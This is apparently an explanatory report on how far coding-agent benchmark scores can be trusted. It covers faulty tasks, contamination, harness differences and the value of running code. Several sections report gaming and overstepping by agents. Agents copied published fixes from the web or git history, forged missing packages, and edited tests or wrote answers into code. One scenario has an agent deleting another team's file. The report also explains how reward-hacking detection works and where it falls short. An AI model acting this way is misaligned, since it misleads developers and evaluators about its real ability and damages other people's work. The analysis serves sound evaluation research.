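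A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the colleagues, and real colleagues might be more forthcoming or less patient. The completion rate is a harsh measure, since an assignment with one failed test counts as incomplete, just like one with 50. The completion rate is more relevant to someone who wants to hand over an assignment and not look at it again. A developer who plans to finish the work would learn more from the share of tests passed, although fixing a failed test could take a one-line correction or require writing a whole missing component.

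*Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports a similar gap in a benchmark from the payments company Stripe, where agents connect software to its payment system. The average score was 78.1%, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check. An all-or-nothing standard is easier to justify there because a single mistake can charge a customer the wrong amount.

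## Can the scores be trusted?

The best resolve rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Then OpenAI's July 2026 audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Agents can still score well above 70% because some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete patches, and an agent can sometimes pass an unfair test by remembering the developers' fix or looking it up. The benchmark can therefore underrate an agent on some tasks and overrate it on others.

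### Tests that reject correct patches

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro only that February, when it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of Verified's 500 tasks, chosen because the o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks.

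The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required one particular implementation. In one task, the agent has to make pylint, a program that checks Python code, show type hints in the diagrams it draws. The hidden tests import `get_annotation`, a function that the developers added in their fix but the issue never mentions. A patch without a function of that name fails with an import error before any test can run, even if it draws the diagrams correctly. Three engineers checked each task for faults like this when OpenAI created Verified in 2024, but they evidently missed some.

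In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. For example, one pull request to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three issues. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, but its tests check all three.

The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3, where faults are likely to be more common. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. The audit did not cover 362 of the benchmark's tasks, so the total number of faulty tasks may be higher.

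For the July audit of SWE-Bench Pro, an automated filter compared each task's instructions and tests with models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Agents based on Codex then investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and read nearby code, which helped them distinguish vague instructions from ones that a programmer could work out from the project's conventions. A researcher made the final decisions, which put the number of broken tasks at 200 (27.4%). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view before consulting the automated analysis, and counted 249 broken tasks (34.1%). Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so neither count includes faults that the filter missed. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

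For SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 tasks. Their engineers spent 404 hours on the reviews.

| Main fault | Likely effect on scores | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grading setup decides the result, whatever the patch | Too low | 228 | 19 |
| The tests require something the instructions omit | Too low | 119 | 22 |
| The instructions contradict the tests | Too low | 10 | 5 |
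| The instructions give away the solution | Too high | 18 | 4 |
| The tests miss part of the change | Too high | 1 | 33 |
| Other | | 15 | 6 |

The 480 tasks are 66% of the benchmark, about twice OpenAI's estimate, but the two counts measure different things. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only task-specific change was to the grading files, often to stop the harness from running the whole project's tests. The engineers also rejected the automated flags on 45 tasks, most of which had been flagged for giving away the solution.

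Some of these faults had lowered agents' scores. Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 lost 44 runs on the old version because the grading program could not apply the hidden tests over a file that the agent had also edited. Before the repairs, every agent setup tested had failed 18 of 27 tasks with faulty instructions. Afterwards, all the leading systems solved 15. The old scores on those tasks had mostly reflected the faulty instructions rather than the agents' ability.

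### Answers learned in training

Language models learn from huge amounts of public text and code, which can include a benchmark's issues and the developers' fixes. This is called *contamination*. A contaminated model may reproduce a fix that it could not have worked out.

OpenAI noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them, from Django, required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not clearly specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2.

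OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had each task's description, reference patch and tests, and up to 15 turns to try different prompts. One judge model rated how much the answers revealed about the task beyond what was in the prompts, and another checked that GPT-5 had not leaked the answer itself. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash was given only a task's identification number, yet it described the issue, in which Django accepted usernames ending in a line break, and wrote out the fix with the correct line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment verbatim from another project's code.

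Such answers are strong evidence that a model has seen a task, but they don't measure how much this raised its score, since the model might have been able to find the fix unaided. Failure to recite a fix is weak evidence that the model hasn't seen the task, because it might still vaguely remember which file changed, and that could help it.

Memorization may explain some surprisingly high scores. In one run, Liu and Han had Claude Opus 5.5 attempt 492 of the Verified tasks in Claude Code without web access, and it failed only 34. The run left out eight tasks, so it included at least 74 of the 82 faulty ones. The model must have passed at least 40 tasks that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible to solve fairly. It may have memorized the fixes or been good at guessing what the developers would have done.

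OpenAI found less contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete reference patch. But repairing the tasks, as Dan and colleagues did, doesn't prevent contamination from fixes that were public before a model was trained. Newer or private tasks protect better against this. Developers can also put a *canary string*, a unique piece of text, in benchmark files so that AI companies can find the files and exclude them from training data.

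### Answers fetched during the run

An agent with web access can look up the fix instead of remembering it. In early runs by Liu and Han, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked all network traffic except calls to the model.

Jain measured the effect for Cursor in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. An auditing agent read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro without being told which had passed. In 57% of them, the model found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the web and copied the fix almost exactly. In 9%, it found the fix in the repository's git history, because the benchmark's copy still contained later commits. The model had retrieved the answer in 63% of the successful runs.

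Jain then removed the later history, blocked most of the web and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, a large drop but much smaller than one might expect from the 63% figure. About 400 successful runs had retrieved the fix, but the number of resolved tasks fell by only about 100, so the model could apparently solve roughly three quarters of those tasks without the answer. Dan and colleagues report a similar result for a leading model that had copied fixes on 351 solved tasks. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them.

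Fetching can also change which agent scores higher. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, Cursor's own model Composer 2.5 scored 79.2% with normal access and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.3%. Under the restrictions, Composer fell to 71.6% and Opus to 76.1%. Cursor sells coding tools, but the finding is more convincing because it makes Cursor's own model look worse. Fetching also rose when the prompt told the agent to keep working without stopping.

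The US standards agency NIST treats looking ahead in a repository's history to see how someone else solved the problem as cheating. A developer would be glad if an agent found an existing fix, but an agent working on a new bug in real software would have none to find.

### Reward hacking

Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* defines *reward hacking* as earning a good score on a task without showing the ability the task is supposed to measure. Fetching a published solution and editing the tests both count under this definition.

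An agent that got hold of the date library's hidden tests, for example, could change the condition in both files to `year % 100 != 0 or year == 2000`. All five tests would pass, but 29 February 2400 would still produce an error.

Some hacks do not change the project's code. SWE-Bench Pro's original harness graded each patch in the same container the agent had used. Dan and colleagues showed that a script could get full marks by replacing Python with a program that printed "PASSED". Real agents found subtler hacks. When Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Inkling could not download a package they needed, they sometimes forged one. These runs passed in the agent's container but failed in a clean one, because the forged package was not part of the patch.

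Artificial Analysis checks for reward hacking in two ways. On FrontierCode, a program searches the record of each run for signs such as access to the original pull request. Clear violations score zero, and Claude Opus 5.5 reviews doubtful cases. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 reads every command and result in each passing run, along with the reference solution. An agent may look up information, such as a library's documentation, but may not copy the expected output. An agent that looks for the solution, finds nothing and then does the work also passes.

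The published rate for each benchmark is the percentage of all attempts that initially passed but were then scored zero for reward hacking. An attempt that cheats but still fails does not count toward it.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by an AI safety company in December 2026, measures cheating more broadly. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments, and that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent asked to free some disk space deleted a large file that another team was using. These are some of the results:

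| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. For Opus 5.5, the range is 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences near the top of the table mean little. The gap between the top and bottom scores is far too large to be due to chance.

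How often an agent cheats depends a great deal on the opportunities it has, so a high rate here does not mean that the same share of a model's coding results is fake. Under the restrictions of SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues caught Gemini 3.8 Flash forging packages on only three of 642 tasks.

Detection is imperfect as well. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) let agents edit test files or write the expected answers directly into their code, and compared three ways to catch this: extra hidden tests, a check for edited test files, and a language model as judge. The judge was very good at detecting clear cases, and the extra tests added little. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to find cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and treats the results as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases. NIST had people confirm each case it reported, which removes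 false alarms but does not find missed cases.

### Patches that pass but should not be merged

A patch can pass the tests and still be wrong, even if nobody cheated. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, an agent had to add a cache to Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off. The tests covered only what happened when the cache failed, so a cache that stored nothing would have passed. Dan and colleagues discarded the task.

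Weak tests are hard to spot, and language models seem to overlook them more than people do. In OpenAI's July audit, poor test coverage was the fault engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Dan and colleagues also cite two studies of SWE-bench in which many patches that passed the tests behaved differently from the developers' fix. A difference in behaviour isn't always a bug, but the tests couldn't establish whether these differences were.

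A patch that behaves correctly can still score zero on FrontierCode if it fails one of the benchmark's blocking criteria. Artificial Analysis explains that a patch that meets them all scores between 70% and 100%. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 45.5% on FrontierCode 2.0, so between 45.5% and 65% of its patches were acceptable. The share is 45.5% if every acceptable patch scored 100%, and 65% if every one scored 70%. The remaining 35% to 54.5% had a fault serious enough for a maintainer to reject them.

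GPT-6 Astra averaged 42.8% on FrontierCode, which puts its share of acceptable patches between about 43% and 61%. It resolved 96.9% of SWE-Bench Pro V2. The gap is a good reason not to assume that every patch that passes SWE-Bench Pro V2 is ready to merge, but it does not measure how many passing patches are bad, because the two benchmarks use different tasks and FrontierCode's are probably harder.

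### Differences due to chance

The same agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so one different choice early in a run can lead the agent to run a different search, open a different file and write a different patch.

In a 2026 study cited by Liu and Han, Bjarnason and colleagues ran each agent ten times on SWE-bench Verified without changing it. An agent's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token. Their standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, could exceed 1.5 points.

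A standard deviation of 1.5 points implies that many tasks could go either way. If an agent solves task *i* with probability *pᵢ*, and the results are independent, the standard deviation of the number of tasks solved is:

√[*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*) + … + *pₙ*(1 − *pₙ*)]

Tasks that the agent always solves or always fails add no variation between runs. On 500 tasks, a standard deviation of 1.5 points is 7.5 tasks. Producing that much variation would take 225 tasks with a 50% chance of success each, or a larger number with chances closer to 0 or 100%.

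Random variation between runs matters most for small improvements. If two identical agents each run once, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points. One agent will therefore beat the other by two points or more about a third of the time. A company that ran one agent ten times and published the best result would gain about 2.3 points on average without improving the agent. Publishing the average would be honest and would also reduce the variation, since the average of four runs has half the standard deviation of a single run.

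More runs cannot correct the other problems. An agent that fetches the answer every time will have a very stable score.

### What to ask about a published score

Suppose a company announces that its new agent resolves 82% of SWE-Bench Pro, two points more than a rival. A reader should first ask which version of the tasks the company used. On the original set, 82% would have beaten the best result OpenAI reported in July 2026. On V2, it would be lower than the scores of all 11 systems Dan and colleagues tested.

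The next question is what the agent could access during the run. If it had the open web or the repository's later history, the score reflects looking things up as well as programming, and someone should have examined the successful runs. It also helps to know whether the harness graded the patch in a clean container. Even with the network blocked, the model may have learned the fixes in training, so a similar score on private or very recent tasks would be reassuring.

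The two-point lead needs separate evidence from several runs of both agents on the same tasks under the same limits, and the company should publish the average with a margin of error. Dan and colleagues score Opus 5 at 99.4% on V2 (range 98.4% to 99.8%) and Fable 5.1 at 99.1% (range 98.0% to 99.6%). They do not treat gaps this small between the strongest systems as differences in ability.

Finally, the scores depend on how Artificial Analysis counts attempts that go wrong. It gives zero to an attempt that crashes or runs out of time. If a provider's safety system blocks an attempt, the company retries it up to ten times before recording a zero. Some agents switch to another model after a refusal, and the company scores the finished work as usual, so part of a model's score may come from a different model.

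## What does the loop add over a single prompt?

With static prompting, a model's first answer is also its last. A loop adds four things: the model can explore the repository, run code, revise its work after feedback, and sometimes try more than once. A method can include some of these without the others:

| Method | Explores | Runs code | Revises | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, then one prompt | No | No | No | One |
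| SWE-agent's ordinary loop | Yes | Yes | Yes | One |
| Agentless | In fixed stages | Only to choose a patch | No | Up to 40 patches |
| Claude Code with execution forbidden | Yes | No | Only by rereading | One |

### Two early comparisons

In 2024, SWE-agent raised the best score on the full SWE-bench from 3.8% to 12.47%. The previous best system retrieved files and prompted the model without interaction. The improvement was a strong argument for agents, but SWE-agent had added exploration, execution, revision and purpose-built commands all at once. Some of the improvement may have come from finding the right file more often.

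Agentless seemed to point the other way. With GPT-4o, its fixed script resolved 96 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite (32%), while SWE-agent had resolved 18% with the older GPT-4 Turbo. Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Putting It All into Context*, later compared Agentless with the OpenHands loop on SWE-bench Verified, using the same models for both:

| Model | Agentless | OpenHands loop |
|---|---|---|
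| GPT-4o | 36.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32.0% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45.2% | 58.0% |

The OpenHands loop scored lower than Agentless with three models and almost 13 points higher with the fourth. The Gemini 1.5 Pro row is not quite fair to OpenHands, because Agentless scored only 11.0% with that model until the researchers fixed its parsing, and they made no similar repairs to OpenHands.

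Comparing Agentless with OpenHands doesn't isolate the effect of any one part of the loop either. Agentless removes both the model's control over the next step and its chance to revise, but it still runs tests to choose among patches. It also chose from eight patches per task, while OpenHands had one run.

### Can one long prompt replace exploring?

An agent explores because it starts with only a small part of the code. Jiang and colleagues pointed out that the whole repository is available from the start, so a model with a large enough context window could read it all. When a repository didn't fit, they had the model rank the files by name and location, removed comments and test files, and added code in order of rank until the prompt was full. The model then restated the relevant code, reasoned step by step and wrote its edits.

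With this method, Gemini 2.5 Pro resolved 50.8% of SWE-bench Verified, slightly more than it did with Agentless or OpenHands. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a smaller context window, so Gemini 1.5 Pro first picked six files for it. Claude then resolved 48.6%, well below the 58.0% it resolved in the loop.

Prompt wording had a large effect. On a sample of 100 tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 32% to 9% without the instruction to reason step by step. A poor score for static prompting may therefore be due more to the prompt than to the lack of a loop.

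Executing code also contributed to Jiang and colleagues' main results, because the harness generated eight patches per task and used tests and a vote to pick one. Hrubec and Cito (2026), in *Reducing Token Usage of State-in-Context Agents using Minification*, omitted this selection step. They used one prompt to rank the files and another, averaging about 90,000 tokens, to write a single patch. The model could try again only if the patch was invalid or badly formatted. With this setup, GPT-5-mini resolved 50.0% of SWE-bench Verified.

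The same model resolved 60.8% in mini-SWE-agent, according to leaderboard results in Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), *Harness Engineering for Software Engineering via Modular Executable Dev-Primitives*. The settings may have differed, but this suggests that the whole loop added about 11 percentage points for this model.

Exploration could account for a good part of that. Hrubec and Cito's prompts contained about 91% of the files that needed changing. If the missing files made 9% of the tasks unsolvable, and the model would otherwise have solved those tasks as often as the rest, finding the files would have added about five percentage points.

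Long prompts can also fail badly. *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (Raju, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 64,000-token prompts that always included the right files. Qwen3-Coder-30B solved seven of 100 tasks and GPT-5-nano solved none, although GPT-5-nano solved 31 when run in mini-SWE-agent. Many of the patches from the long prompts had incorrect line numbers or targeted files that did not exist.

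Raju and colleagues conclude that prompts of this length exceed what current models can reason about. But their models wrote diffs with line numbers, which models often get wrong even in short prompts. Hrubec and Cito used search-and-replace blocks instead. A loop would have given the model an error message and a chance to correct the patch, though a harness could provide much of that benefit with a single retry.

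*LongCodeBench* (2025) made the search harder by filling prompts with randomly chosen files, up to a million tokens. Raju and colleagues report that its best result was 22%, by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which resolved 50.8% of the tasks in Jiang and colleagues' test. The two tests differed in both their tasks and the text surrounding the relevant code. Jiang and colleagues put the most relevant files first, and in a separate test Gemini 1.5 Pro did better when the files it needed were at the front.

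Reading everything is also expensive, so exploring is partly a way to save money. Jiang and colleagues' method cost $2.60 per task, compared with $0.87 for OpenHands and $0.25 for Agentless. They estimate that caching could reduce their method's cost to about $0.73 for someone who asks many questions about the same code.

### What happens when agents cannot run code?

In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) removed only code execution from the agent loop. They began with 7,745 public records of runs by four agents, including SWE-agent and OpenHands, with 12 models. The agents ran tests an average of 8.8 times per task. Averages ranged from 2.0 for GPT-5.2 in mini-SWE-agent to 18.7 for Claude 4 Sonnet in OpenHands.

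Tests passed more often late in a run than early on. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet in OpenHands, the share of tests that passed rose from 42% to 72%. Lin and colleagues suggest that agents understand the problem better as they go. Another, simpler explanation is that a test that reproduces a bug should fail until the agent fixes it.

For the main experiment, they took the first 100 tasks from SWE-bench Lite and the first 100 from Verified. They ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, and OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much weaker open model. Each agent attempted each task under five conditions, for a total of 3,000 attempts:

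- **Forbidden:** the prompt told the agent not to run tests or project scripts, and the packages the project needed were not installed.
- **Budget of 1 or 3:** running a test suite cost one point and running a script cost 0.3.
- **Told of cost:** the agent could run anything but was asked to consider whether each run was worthwhile.
- **Free:** the prompt placed no limits on execution.

Agents could read, search and edit files in every condition. These are the resolve rates:

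| Agent and tasks | Forbidden | Budget of 1 | Budget of 3 | Told of cost | Free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63% | 61% | 62% | 63% | 64% |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64% | 64% | 65% | 67% | 67% |
| Codex, Lite | 74% | 68% | 69% | 71% | 73% |
| Codex, Verified | 73% | 72% | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7% | 14% | 7% | 9% | 6% |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13% | 17% | 11% | 13% | 14% |

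Letting the two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, execute code freely raised the resolve rate by an average of 1.25 percentage points compared with forbidding execution. Forbidding it cut Claude Code's token use by 56% to 62% and its running time by about half. It cut Codex's token use by 13.5% on Lite and by less than 1% on Verified.

The agents were only asked to keep to the budgets. With a budget of one, Claude Code still tried to run tests about six times per task, so its results in the middle columns give little evidence about the effect of limiting test runs. Under the ban, it still tried about 0.8 times per task, though only half of those attempts produced a usable result. Lin and colleagues therefore blocked the commands for running tests and repeated the Verified tasks. Claude Code resolved 63%, four percentage points fewer than when it could run tests freely.

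Success rates did not differ significantly between agents forbidden to execute code and agents free to do so, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from execution. Across the two commercial agents, 21 attempts succeeded only with free execution and 16 succeeded only when it was forbidden. From these counts, a rough 95% range for the effect of free execution on the success rate runs from a loss of 1.7 percentage points to a gain of 4.2.

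Contamination could also hide a benefit, since a model that remembers the fix has less need to test it. Lin and colleagues point out that OpenCode's model also gained nothing on average, even though it finished training before Verified came out. But the model could still have seen the fixes, which were public before the benchmark existed. An agent's two patches for the same task were identical in only 24% of cases for Claude Code and 1% for Codex, which is better evidence against simple recitation.

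### Why execution made so little difference

The commercial agents often did not revise their first patch. They made only one edit in 54% to 66% of cases, whether or not they could run code. They also rarely needed to run code to find the bug. On the tasks that each agent solved both with and without execution, it edited a correct file more than 95% of the time even when it could not run anything.

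When Claude Code did run code before its first edit on those tasks, only 49% of the runs produced anything that could help locate the bug. The rest mostly ended in setup errors or output that did not point to any particular code.

The agents' checks usually missed the mistake when the first patch was wrong, which is when execution should help most. Lin and colleagues looked at tasks that an agent failed under both conditions even though it had tested its work. Claude Code's own tests had passed at least once on 81% of these tasks, and Codex's had passed on all of them, but the patches still failed the hidden tests.

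In the date library, for example, a model that didn't think of dates given as text would neither fix them nor test them.

By contrast, OpenCode's own tests passed on only 11% of such tasks, so the model usually had access to evidence that something was wrong. Free execution also produced so much output that it crowded the model's 65,000-token context window. On Lite, OpenCode submitted a patch on 74 tasks with a budget of one but on only 50 with free execution.

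Lin and colleagues did not find that execution mattered more for complicated fixes. On the 13 Verified tasks where the developers had changed at least four separate blocks of code, Claude Code solved six without execution and three with it. The sample is far too small to conclude that execution was harmful.

### How much could a better check add?

A simple formula shows why the quality of the check matters so much:

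success = *p* + (1 − *p*)*dr*

Here *p* is the chance that the first patch is correct, *d* is the chance that a check exposes a wrong patch, and *r* is the chance that the model then repairs it. Suppose *p* is 0.63, about what Claude Code achieved without execution, and *r* is 0.4.

| Chance that a check exposes an error (*d*) | Success | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 65.2% | 2.2 points |
| 0.5 | 70.4% | 7.4 points |
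| 1 | 77.8% | 14.8 points |

The values of *d* and *r* are illustrative, but with weak checks the formula gives a gain about as small as the one Lin and colleagues measured. Running the same weak check ten times would not increase the gain.

The formula doesn't account for correct patches that the model breaks during revision. A bad test can fail on correct code and lead the model to change the code until it is wrong. If this happened to 3.5% of the correct first patches, it would cancel the 2.2-point gain in the first row.

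### Do agents benefit from writing their own tests?

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied six models in mini-SWE-agent on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote new test files on 83.6% of tasks and resolved 74.4%. GPT-5.2 wrote them on 2.4% and resolved 71.8%. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them on 97.6% and resolved 63.4%.

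These figures mostly compare different models, so Chen and colleagues also changed the prompt. They asked two models to write at least one new test file and told two others not to write any:

| Model | Change to the prompt | Tasks resolved before | Tasks resolved after | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
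| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in resolved tasks was statistically significant. GPT-5.2 solved 27 tasks that it had previously failed and failed 27 that it had previously solved, which could easily be ordinary variation between runs. Kimi's loss of 13 tasks could also be due to chance, but the data are compatible with a real loss of up to 6.4 percentage points, which might outweigh the benefit of using half the tokens.

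This suggests that telling an agent to write more tests is not enough to make it more successful. It doesn't show whether execution itself helps, because models that wrote no test files could still run the project's existing tests or try a line of code in the shell.

The contents of the test files may help explain why. All five models that wrote enough test files to compare used more statements that print a value than assertions, which check a value automatically. The model has to judge for itself whether a printed value is right, and if it has misunderstood the issue, it may well accept a wrong one.

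### When someone else writes the test

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *EXECCRITIC*, addressed this problem by giving the two jobs to separate agents:

1. A test agent reads the issue and the original code, and writes a test without seeing any patch.
2. The harness runs the test on the original code and accepts it only if it fails there. The test agent has up to five tries.
3. A repair agent writes a patch, and the harness runs the test on it.
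4. If the test fails, the repair agent gets the output and can revise the patch up to five times. It cannot change the test.
5. If the test passes, the harness submits the patch. The repair agent can also submit a patch that fails if it believes the test is wrong.

In one Django task, the first patch checked an argument's type only if the argument counted as true in Python. An empty list counts as false, so it skipped the check. The test used an empty list and failed, and the repair agent corrected the condition.

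Tao and colleagues then kept the same Qwen-3.5-35B repair agent and changed who wrote the tests. They called a test valid if it failed on the original code and passed with the developers' fix.

| Source of the test | Valid tests | Resolve rate on Verified |
|---|---|---|
| No added test | | 61.2% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B | 22.2% | 57.3% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B, trained to write tests | 62.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 65.3% |
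| The benchmark's own fail-to-pass tests | | 69.4% |

The agent's resolve rate, averaged over three runs, was lower with bad tests than with no added tests, and it rose with the share of valid tests. This is better evidence about feedback than a comparison of agents that run tests more or less often, because the repair model and procedure stayed the same.

*REAgent* (2026) is more optimistic about weak tests and argues that they can still help substantially. The average share of its tests that were correct ranged from 23% to 46%, compared with 13% when a model wrote tests without additional guidance. Qwen's tests in ExecCritic were correct 22% of the time, just below that range, and did harm. How many bad tests an agent can tolerate probably depends on how the harness uses them, since passing a bad test in ExecCritic ends the run.

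Stronger models can benefit too. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 81.5% to 85.7% on Verified with tests it wrote in the separate role. On SWE-Bench Pro, its tests raised the score only from 61.6% to 62.3%, while the benchmark's own tests raised it to 73.4%. Tao and colleagues suggest that one generated test covers too little on Pro because a typical task there has three fail-to-pass tests, compared with one on Verified.

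The results with the benchmark's own tests also give a lower bound on how good the models are at repair. On Verified, 18.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's first patches were wrong, and these tests raised its resolve rate by 8.2 points, so *dr* was about 0.44. Since *d* cannot be more than 1, *r* must have been at least that high. For Qwen, the same calculation gives at least 0.21, so the weaker model may fail to repair most of its mistakes even with an excellent test.

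Tao and colleagues also trained the repair agent, which raised its resolve rate to 68.3% without an added test. Together, the two trained agents reached 72.6%. Writing the tests and making the revisions took extra computation, and the researchers did not check how much a single agent would have gained from the same amount of computation.

### Work that depends more on execution

The studies so far are mostly about fixing bugs in well-known Python projects. Jin and colleagues tested a wider range of work with HERMES, a harness that gives each relevant file its own instance of a model. Each instance edits its file and sends messages to the others, and the harness then runs the project and sends any failure back to the files that seem responsible. With GPT-5.6 Sol, removing execution feedback lowered the scores on four benchmarks:

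| Benchmark | Full HERMES | Without execution feedback | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 97.0% | 93.8% | 3.2 |
| SWE Refactor Bench | 31.0% | 21.5% | 9.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 51.8% | 43.6% | 8.2 |
| DevOps-Gym | 55.4% | 48.2% | 7.2 |

The loss on Verified is close to the four points Claude Code lost when it could not run tests. On SWE Refactor Bench, where the agent must convert a whole repository to different technology, HERMES lost nearly a third of its score. In this kind of work, a change in one file can break many others, and running the project is a good way to find out which.

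HERMES may depend on execution more than an ordinary agent does, because no single model has all the edited files in its context. More feedback helped little beyond three rounds of revision, as raising the limit to five added at most 0.9 points on any of the benchmarks.

Some tasks require running the code. If a server slows down after a few hours, the agent may need to watch it run, because the source code doesn't show how much memory the server is using. In the NetworkX task from Terminal-Bench, a model can reason about which algorithm should be faster, but it has to run the code to measure the difference. Lin and colleagues limit their conclusion to SWE-bench-style bug fixing, and name performance work and some security problems as likely exceptions.

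### Trying more than once

Several attempts can help even without a loop, since a script can send the same prompt again. Jiang and colleagues generated eight patches for each task and compared the share of tasks with at least one correct patch to the share where the harness selected a correct one:

| Method | At least one correct | Correct patch selected |
|---|---|---|
| Long prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.2% | 50.8% |
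| Files chosen by Gemini 1.5 Pro, patch by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59.2% | 48.6% |
| Agentless, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.8% | 45.2% |

With the first two methods, the harness submitted a wrong patch on about 10% of the tasks even though it had a correct one. Better tests would also help the harness choose among finished patches.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 58.0% of tasks in a single OpenHands run. With repeated prompting, at least one of its eight patches was correct for 59.2% of tasks. The loop did not clearly solve tasks that repeated prompting could not, but it produced one patch per task, so nobody had to pick the correct one out of eight.

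## How much of the result is the harness, and how much the model?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved almost 13 percentage points more tasks in the OpenHands loop than in Agentless, so the software around a model can change its score. But those two designs have little in common, and a developer today is more likely to choose between complete harnesses with similar loops, such as Claude Code and OpenCode. Studies from 2026 that held the model fixed disagree about how much that choice matters. Some found differences of more than 20 points, and others found hardly any.

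### Why some studies find large differences

Liu and Han cite two of the largest spreads in scores across harnesses. In *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), six harnesses running the same set of models differed by 23.8 points, and in *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), five harnesses running one model differed by 27.4 points.

A benchmark needs code called an adapter to give each harness the task, start it in the right container and collect its patch. One harness in *Claw-SWE-Bench* scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with the full one. The adapter alone made a difference of 54 points, twice the spread between the five harnesses. An agent could correct both copies of the leap-year rule and still get no credit because the adapter failed to collect its patch. The benchmark now connects every harness through a shared protocol, which should reduce the problem, but a low score in a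 less careful comparison may be a poor measure of the harness.

A later version of Harness-Bench shows how much one bad combination can affect the overall picture. It pairs seven harnesses with ten models on 274 general work tasks, such as cleaning sales data or updating a repository, and gives partial credit for the parts an agent completes. These are the best and worst harnesses for five of the models:

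| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.5 (Nanobot) | 73.1 (OpenClaw) | 6.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 61.8 (Nanobot) | 70.3 (OpenCode) | 8.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 60.0 (Claude Code) | 69.5 (OpenCode) | 9.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.2 (Nanobot) | 59.6 (Hermes) | 7.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 25.9 (Goose) | 65.1 (OpenCode) | 39.2 |

Without Qwen3.8-27B, six of the seven harnesses have average scores between 66.3 and 67.6, and only Nanobot is clearly lower, at 63.0.

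Yao and colleagues measure how well a model and a harness suit each other by comparing their score with what one would expect from their separate averages:

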